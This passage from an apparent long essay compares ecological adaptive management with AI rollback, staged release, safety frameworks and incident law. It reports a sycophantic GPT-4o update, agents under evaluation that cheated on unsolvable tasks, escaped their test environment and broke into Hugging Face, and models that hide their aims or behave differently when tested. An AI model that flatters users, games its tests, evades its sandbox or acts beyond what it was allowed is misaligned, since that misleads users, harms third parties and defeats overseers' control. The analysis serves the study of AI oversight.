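Walters regarded all the reasons he gave for the failure of adaptive management as institutional in some sense, including the reliance on modelling, which let agencies put off acting. Managers thought experiments were too expensive, particularly to monitor, or too risky for sensitive species. He agreed in many cases, but pointed out that they were often comparing the experiment with a safe baseline that did not exist. He also accused researchers and managers of "deplorable self-interest" in treating experiments as a threat to their existing programmes. He found deep conflicts within the conservation community too, for example where an endangered species had prospered under the old management and restoring the ecosystem would harm it. He thought these conflicts had become a greater obstacle than the traditional conflict between ecology and industries such as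 power production. The 2026 decisions at Glen Canyon suggest that the traditional conflict is still strong.

In 2011 the ecologists Craig Allen and Lance Gunderson listed nine "pathologies" of adaptive management, including leaving out the people affected, suppressing surprises, talking instead of acting, failing to use monitoring results, and lacking leadership. Only one of the nine, the difficulty of experiments, is specific to adaptive management, and Allen and Gunderson acknowledged that the pathologies could occur in any type of resource management. This weakens the list as an explanation of why adaptive management in particular fails. Agencies may carry out many ambitious policies badly, and the failure may be easier to see in adaptive management because people can check its steps.

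Johnson and Pine argue that the failures are predictable from what institutions reward. An official who admits uncertainty invites criticism from politicians and the public, and may have moved on before the lessons prove useful. An agency that consistently rewards compliance over candour will, over the years, promote people who are poorly suited to running experiments. Under pressure, it wants one authoritative prediction, for example of how bad the bass invasion in the Grand Canyon will be, rather than several to test.

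Johnson and Pine want agencies to reward managers who change course on good evidence, to keep a written record of every decision and the reasons for it, and to create a permanent post for a "decision analyst" with no policy agenda. The analyst would carry the process from planning into action. Most successful programmes have had a champion who did this, and Walters had come to see the lack of one as a main reason why proposals died. Creating the post seems sensible, but nobody has compared agencies that have one with similar agencies that don't.

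The institutional explanations fit the three programmes better than the technical ones. At Glen Canyon, the scientists learned what they set out to learn about sand, but the value of electricity stood in the way of further releases. In the Northwest, Goosenest showed that researchers could run a replicated forest experiment, but few other areas had the money or the freedom to try. The evidence from the Missouri is more mixed, because the sturgeon's biology was hard to work out even after the programme improved its methods. The two kinds of explanation also overlap, since slow, noisy ecosystems need long and expensive monitoring, which an agency on an annual budget struggles to fund.

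A weakness of the institutional account is that it can explain nearly any failure after the event. The projects that went ahead don't settle the matter either. None of the fifteen papers from 2009 reported that cost or conflict with interested groups had been an obstacle, but projects stopped by cost or conflict would not have been among them. The duck programme is a better test because it had clear authority, reliable counts and a decision every year, and even its managers did not experiment. Good institutions seem to let managers learn from ordinary decisions without making them much keener to experiment.

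### Steady targets and permission to disturb

Most managers in these programmes were responsible for keeping something steady. The Bureau has to keep Lake Powell high enough to generate power, the Forest Service had to protect the remaining old forest, and the Corps had to run its dams for navigation and flood control while avoiding further harm to protected species. Managers with such duties have reason to favour engineering resilience, and no agency in the three programmes had the job of measuring ecological resilience.

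Agencies had good reason to be cautious, because an experiment that comes close enough to find the edge of a basin of attraction may push the system over it. This argument is strong for a sturgeon population with almost no surviving young, but it applies much less to a flood half the size of those the river used to have every spring. The Glen Canyon floods restored some of the variation that the dam had removed, as Holling and Meffe's Golden Rule recommends, and the operators could stop them by closing the outlets.

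Utilities can buy replacement power for a summer, at a cost of millions of dollars. Once smallmouth bass have settled in a river, they are very difficult to remove, much like the largemouth bass in Peter Lake. In its 2026 refusal, the Bureau kept the turbines running to avoid a recoverable loss, and accepted a greater risk of an invasion that it might not be able to reverse.

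## Returning to an earlier version after an AI failure

The Bureau of Reclamation cannot return the Colorado to its state before the bass came through the dam. A company that runs a hosted AI model can at least roll the model itself back to a stored copy. Engineers know the earlier state exactly and can measure the return to it in hours, so rollback comes very close to pure engineering resilience. After failures in 2025 and 2026, AI developers and operators used rollback or one of several substitutes, with mixed results.

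### What a developer can do

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how a developer should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The researchers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted their plan from cybersecurity, where organisations decide in advance how to handle a break-in. The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery with a review of what went wrong. During preparation, the developer sets the triggers for action, some automatic, and works out what customers will use instead if the service stops.

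The corrections range from blocking a single user to destroying the model. The table adds rollback and shows what each correction restores.

| Correction | What it restores | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | The model's previous behaviour | Whatever people or agents did with the faulty version |
| Blocking some users, or limiting how often people can use the model | Ordinary or slower service for everyone else | The fault, which remaining users may still meet |
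| Switching off a feature or filtering outputs | The rest of the service | The model's underlying ability, which users may find a way to reach |
| Barring a use, such as high-stakes applications | Service for other uses | The barred job, which someone else now has to do |
| Withdrawing the model | Nothing, although it stops further harm through the service | Every business that had come to depend on the model |

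Only rollback restores an earlier state. Restrictions give up part of the service so that the rest can continue, which is closer to Holling's idea of maintaining the existence of a function. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users discover they can now build effective agents on the model. Political groups use these agents to destabilise a small country. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the culprits.

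The 2023 paper mentions rollback mainly in a warning and does not treat it as a separate category. The warning is that a developer withdrawing a model may have to withdraw earlier versions too, if it is unclear whether returning to one would solve the problem. The paper is about catastrophic risks, and when a model's capabilities are the danger, the previous version often has nearly the same ones.

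Withdrawing an AI model gets harder with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as customers came to depend on them, since a sudden shutdown could break those customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. Developers have still withdrawn established products. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Anthropic was forced to pull its Fable 5 and Mythos models in June 2026 over concerns that they would help hackers.

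Nobody seems to have replaced this list of corrections, but later work has applied it more widely. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same group of researchers, made the corrections one of several overlapping layers of defence. The larger change came in 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tightened its rules for stopping and restarting work on unreleased models, which the 2023 plan did not cover. That plan also excluded models whose weights are public, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on them.

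### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times over the following year. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of the truth. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company's checks missed the problem.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested them separately. They included fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

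Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version through its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new version's users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the launch process measured. OpenAI gave the test results and user reactions more weight than the expert testers' impressions and launched the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

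The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured how much people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. The new training signal also came from users' approval, so the trial was likely to favour the same behaviour that the training had encouraged. Yearly pasture growth was a similarly misleading measure for the African ranchers.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users posted many examples of its excessive praise on social media. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking for comments on an outline and hearing that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the praise quickly.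 On Monday, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took the first three to discover the problem. The reversal was fast, but it took longer than copying a file.

OpenAI may have restored the old weights but given the model new instructions. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. By his account, the earlier prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery.

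The rollback returned ChatGPT to a milder form of sycophancy that most users had tolerated. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Goldman that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that telling a model not to flatter people might only teach it to avoid flattery that they would notice.

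OpenAI made a repeat less likely by changing its process. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. If it had restored the old model but kept the old tests, its next update could have had much the same fault.

The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that the company had come to see how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The developer Simon Willison told Goldman there was a risk that people would make important life decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good. Restoring the old version on Tuesday did not help anyone who had resigned from a job that weekend with the model's encouragement. OpenAI's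 account has no estimate of how many people acted on such advice, so the size of the lasting harm is unknown.

### Users who wanted the old model back

Three months later, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for the opposite reason. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that users got no notice period and lost the older models as soon as their accounts received the new one.

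Many subscribers objected when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes an online discussion in which subscribers said that GPT-4o suited their work and their way of communicating, and some said that it had felt like a familiar companion. Part of its appeal was a supportive, even complimentary manner that they missed in GPT-5. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o, and by 12 August it was available to all paying users by default.

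Altman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss" and said that the strength of people's attachment had surprised him (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Some of the complaints probably arose because the component that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each question broke down for part of the first day. Altman said in a post, which Willison reproduced, that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

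Here the update was the disturbance, because people had arranged their work and some of their emotional lives around the old model. The complimentary manner that some users wanted back resembles, in a milder form, the fault that OpenAI had reversed in April, so a developer that judges versions by user satisfaction might restore a different one than a developer that judges them by honesty.

OpenAI could respond within days because it still had the old model and enough computing power to run it. Keeping an old version in service for a while is therefore an inexpensive way to prepare for problems with the new one, though users become more attached to the old one the longer it stays.

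### Repair and recurrence in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left the environment meant to isolate them and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated account of the company's response, in which the first repair failed within days.

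In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents breaking the limits on their environment. The leaders who handled the response in July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some early signs.

On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents disabled a piece of internal software. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, the agents were again outside their limits, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents' activity, and a day later they connected it to the attack.

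Judged by how soon normal work resumed, the first repair was a success, since the software was running again within four days. But the breakdown was a symptom. The conditions that had produced it were still there when the evaluations restarted:

- The models were the same. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating in a run that contributed to the main research model.
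- The test was the same. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 per cent came from those 198.
- The supervision was the same. OpenAI had systems that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It also left off many of the safeguards that it applies to its public products.

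OpenAI has since estimated how much the missing supervision mattered. In a test it built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The company also believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. This second estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. Still, the estimated effects are large enough to suggest that ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal.

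After 19 July, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights so that nobody could simply restart it, rather than trying to restore the earlier arrangement. Returning to an older model would have been a doubtful remedy, since the trouble was evidently not confined to one version. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, had also played a smaller part in the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused another unreleased model that had left its test environment.

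OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. The company spent the time strengthening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. Working software had been enough for a restart in early July, but now OpenAI wanted evidence about the models.

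OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof, because in May and June work continued while nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Frequent false alarms could weaken the rule, since staff who keep pausing expensive work unnecessarily will be tempted to dismiss alerts too quickly.

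None of these measures could recover the private data that the agents had taken from Hugging Face. OpenAI described the amount as limited and said the incident had not affected its own customers' data. The recovery also depended on cooperation between the two companies, and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs.

### Waymo's retreat from the freeways

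Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had no earlier version it could trust on freeways. Its cars kept driving into roadworks, and each round of fixes may have reduced the problem but didn't prevent another case.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the early events. On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. In some circumstances, the software gave more weight to avoiding other hazards than to staying out of construction zones, or failed to recognise the zones.

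This time, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating the software on cars it owned. The updates began on 16 June, and freeway service started to return on 25 June. By the end of July, the cars were back on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

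On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles found that the company's driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

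Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered them in five of the 15 metropolitan areas it served. Rides on city streets continued in all 15, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained people at the wheel, which let it collect evidence without leaving the software in sole charge. Waymo issued new recalls after the ban (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). One covered 4,488 cars and concerned 11 entries into closed lanes, a defect for which Waymo still had no final fix on 28 November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

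Returning to the October or May software would have brought back the same fault, but Waymo could return to a smaller set of roads. Passengers could still cross the city, though more slowly, so the service kept its main function while Waymo switched off the part it couldn't make safe.

Narrowing the service has a drawback too. Waymo claims its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and if that held on freeways, sending freeway passengers back to human drivers would cause some injuries. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about how the cars behave around road workers.

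The conditions for reopening the freeways became stricter each time. In April, Waymo waited for mitigations, and in May for an explanation of the causes. In November, the decision passed to a California regulator, which wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### When rollback works

A rough sum helps to explain why rollback served OpenAI fairly well in April 2025 and why a quick restoration failed it in July 2026. Suppose that a faulty system does about the same amount of harm each day. Then

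total harm = h × (D + R) + L

where h is the harm per day, D is the number of days before the developer notices, R is the number of days it takes to reverse the change, and L is the harm that goes on after the reversal. Practising rollback makes R smaller and does nothing else. In April 2025, D was about three days and R about two, so a faster reversal would have helped. In 2026, more than seven weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on the day of the alert. Even an instant reversal would have made almost no difference.

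The sum assumes that going back brings the daily harm close to zero, which requires a known good version. OpenAI had one in April 2025, because people had been using the earlier GPT-4o for some time and its faults were tolerable. Waymo had no such version for freeways. A good version can also stop being good if the world around it changes. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the weights of one company's model leak, and people use that model to get past the safeguards on a second company's model. The second company's older versions would offer little protection, because its latest update did not cause the problem.

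For L to stay small, the harm must also stop when the model does. This is mostly true of a chatbot that gives bad answers, but much less true of an agent, because the effects of its actions remain after a rollback, and not true at all of an open-weight model.

Detecting a failure quickly limits the daily harm and also makes it easier to go back to an earlier version. The longer a version stays in service, the more people build on it, and the more disruption its removal causes, as happened with GPT-4o in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some harms take a long time to appear, such as the loss of skilled workers in a critical industry. Even if an earlier version of the model still existed when someone noticed the loss, restoring it would not bring those workers back.

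The last condition is that the cause of the failure must be absent from the earlier state. For example, suppose engineers remove phosphorus from the murky lake in the lake equation with b = 0.52. If the inflow is 0.05, the lake stays clear as long as they get the phosphorus below the threshold of 0.579. If the inflow is 0.08, no clear state exists, and the lake turns murky again however thoroughly they clean it. OpenAI's first repair in July similarly removed the effects of the failure but not its cause.

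Before restarting, a developer should be able to say what has changed since the failure and why that change should prevent it from happening again. OpenAI could not have done this on 5 July, when it was treating an outage as a security problem in one piece of software. Waymo could have done it in June, since it had identified causes and changed the software to address them, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by November. A plausible explanation helps, but only driving on real roads, or a test that closely resembles it, can show whether the explanation is complete.

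## Whether AI releases meet the conditions for adaptive management

Adaptive management organises decisions around tests of predictions. AI releases seem suited to it in this respect, because a developer that explains why a failure should not recur has made a prediction that its next release tests. Johnson and Pine list seven screening questions and advise considering another approach if a problem fails even one. An ordinary update to a hosted model passes most of them. Releasing an open-weight model fails several, as does any decision about a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

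### Staged release

Staged release is the closest that AI developers come to adaptive management. The developer gives a new model to a small group and widens access if the results are good. OpenAI did this briefly in April 2025, when a small number of users tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before everyone else. Developers can also stage access according to how much they trust the user. Anthropic (2026) has published plans to let vetted partners use a model with safeguards adjusted to their work, while the public gets the standard ones. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an international statement of research priorities, calls for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout like that of a new drug.

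A developer can stage the release of an open-weight model only by holding something back. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from the smallest in February to the largest in November. OpenAI could have stopped at any point, but it could not have recalled the sizes it had already released.

Release stages with few users can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. In a trial with 10,000 people, the expected number of cases is 0.1, and the chance of no cases is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If the developer then opens the model to 100 million people, the fault will seriously harm about 1,000 of them. A trial would need about 300,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of even one case, and someone would still have to recognise it.

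Staging access for users also doesn't address problems that arise before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under evaluation. Anthropic has since added an internal stage, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic calls the rule experimental. Such a wait helps most if the company decides beforehand which findings would lead it to extend the wait.

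### The seven questions, put to AI

A developer has full authority over a model that it hosts, but the overall risk also depends on other companies. Closing the duck season would spare most of the mallards that hunters kill, but one developer's decision to stop releasing models would not reduce AI risk nearly as much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones.

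Releases recur, often within weeks, though the decision to publish a given open-weight model happens only once. Unlike mallards, which are the same species from year to year, each new model differs from the last, so lessons from one apply to the next only as far as the two are alike. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, draws on experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely in the newer ones. It also concedes that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

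People do not agree on a measurable objective for AI releases. ChatGPT's users mocked a flattering model in April 2025, and in August many of them asked for the return of a model that complimented them. Anthropic has committed to explaining whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, but nobody has a unit for measuring those benefits, whereas duck managers can count the birds harvested. Narrower objectives are easier to agree on, such as reducing a driverless car's injuries per million miles.

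The possible choices are not hard to list. Companies can correct a released model, and in 2026 they also acted on unreleased ones by pausing training, putting off the next training run, or keeping a model in-house. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks that followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

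Whether scientists can build plausible models of the response depends on the fault. For something like sycophancy, a developer is better placed than any wildlife agency, because it can randomly assign users to different versions. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, added a new training signal and made greater use of memory, so testing every combination of the two changes would take four versions. If flattery rose in both versions with the new signal, the signal would be the likely cause. If it rose only in the version with both changes, the likely cause would be the combination. OpenAI's trial compared the complete update with the old model, so it could not have shown which change was responsible even if the company had been measuring flattery.

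Nobody can run such an experiment on the danger that AI will speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to manage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, had unusually wide access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

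Monitoring is easier for a hosted model, since every request passes through the developer's computers, but a company can still miss what it is not looking for. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed at the time. The company's best tests of research ability had also saturated, with models scoring too near the top to be told apart. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The developer of an open-weight model sees almost nothing of what people do with it on their own machines.

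The last question is whether managers can change their decisions later. They can for a hosted model, though this becomes harder as customers come to depend on it. Bengio and colleagues regard the spread of an open-weight model's risks as irreversible, so the answer for such a model is no. Developers can also change the rules by which they judge their own decisions, which the question doesn't cover.

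### Safety frameworks as decision rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that names capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and describes those safeguards. Companies choose where to set these thresholds, unlike the threshold in a lake, which exists whether or not anyone has found it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, says the original aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared it unsafe to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to build those protections quickly.

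Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence of a lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk. It may pause in other circumstances, but at its own discretion.

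OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave themselves some flexibility. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cyberattack, but it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on tests designed to alert the company before a model reaches a critical level of capability. Staff work out a response after an alert.

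None of the three companies builds its framework around rival hypotheses. Johnson and Pine call a programme "adaptive in name only" when nobody has written down alternative hypotheses, monitoring is underfunded, and no rule specifies what will change if the results differ from expectations. AI companies can afford monitoring, but they fall short on the other two counts. Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough and lists supporting claims and limitations. An adaptive manager would also state a rival claim, such as that the model has hidden aims, and work out what each claim predicts.

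This is hard partly because a model that conceals its aims well can pass a test meant to detect them. Suppose staff think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has hidden aims. A model without hidden aims would pass their test 99 per cent of the time, and one that has them but conceals them badly would pass 10 per cent of the time. After a pass, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of hidden aims from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if a model with hidden aims would conceal them well enough to pass 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 4.6 per cent. Writing down the rival hypothesis would at least help staff see how little the test had shown.

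Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its safety goals come closer to real predictions. In February 2026 it set out to build an in-house method for getting past its own chemical and biological weapons filters that would be at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the planned comparison, a target date of 1 January 2027, "moderate confidence" of success, and completion on 6 October 2026. This goal was a prediction with a published result, but Anthropic does not treat its safety goals as hard commitments, so missing one would not have obliged it to hold back a model. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing severe alerts is closer to a decision rule, but it covers emergencies, not releases.

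### Thresholds met, changed and dropped

Anthropic logs each change to its policy, which makes its thresholds the easiest to follow.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against any sophisticated insider; it began applying the standard eight days later |
| 10 February 2026 | Judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but found this increasingly hard to rule out |
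| 24 February 2026 | Replaced its promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
| 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
| 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research |
| 10 November 2026 | Announced that it had met the threshold for automated research |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Later that year, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning level for cyberattack capabilities, but not the critical level.

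One way to meet Anthropic's automated research threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply them by 81. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as met if AI greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it by as much, because the overall trend would not be accelerating. It admitted that the threshold had proven difficult to put into practice.

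In a November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much judgement goes into deciding when a threshold has been met.

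Outside reviewers have provided some check on that judgement. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

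Changing a threshold can be a form of learning, as when duck managers rebuilt their models after all four had failed, or a way to avoid an inconvenient rule, and the log alone isn't enough to tell which. In the critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the company concedes objections but doesn't change its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a milder view of the February rewrite. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

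On 30 November, twenty days after announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay was not due to any specific incident and that Amodei attributed it to a higher standard of safety. Because the company acted at its own discretion, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have made the delay longer or unnecessary.

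### What incident-reporting law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require reports of serious failures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it must send the authorities a first report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both state laws exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

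Europe has the strongest link between incident reports and later decisions. Signatories must revise their assessment of a model if an incident seriously undermines that assessment, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will begin producing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents. Another department will recommend changes to the law's definitions. Legislators can learn from both, but a rival developer would struggle to tell from an anonymised summary which of its own safeguards to fix.

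California's SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law would probably cover a similar case only under the deception clause. Managers of lakes and forests learn a good deal from disturbances that the ecosystem survives, and a law that mainly requires reports of disasters will miss most of the comparable AI incidents.

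### Deciding in weeks

Kolt and colleagues proposed borrowing adaptive management for AI policy, and other proposals are more specific about when to act. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of tests stop certain work and notify its rivals, who would stop related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress.

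One objection is that ecosystem managers have a year or more between decisions, while those managing AI releases have weeks. METR's November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks before it was published. The safety documentation for Mythos 5.2 is dated four days after the review. Legislation is slower still. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the policy apparatus "slow and rickety".

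The objection is strong for some risks and weak for others, depending on how much the system changes between measurement and decision. The newest count of mallards is also more than a year old when hunting starts, but the population usually stays within a range that managers understand. Sycophancy showed up within three days, and for faults that appear that quickly, frequent releases give developers more chances to learn in a year than duck managers get in a decade. But if AI gradually erodes a profession's skills, dozens of releases may pass before anyone has measured the effect.

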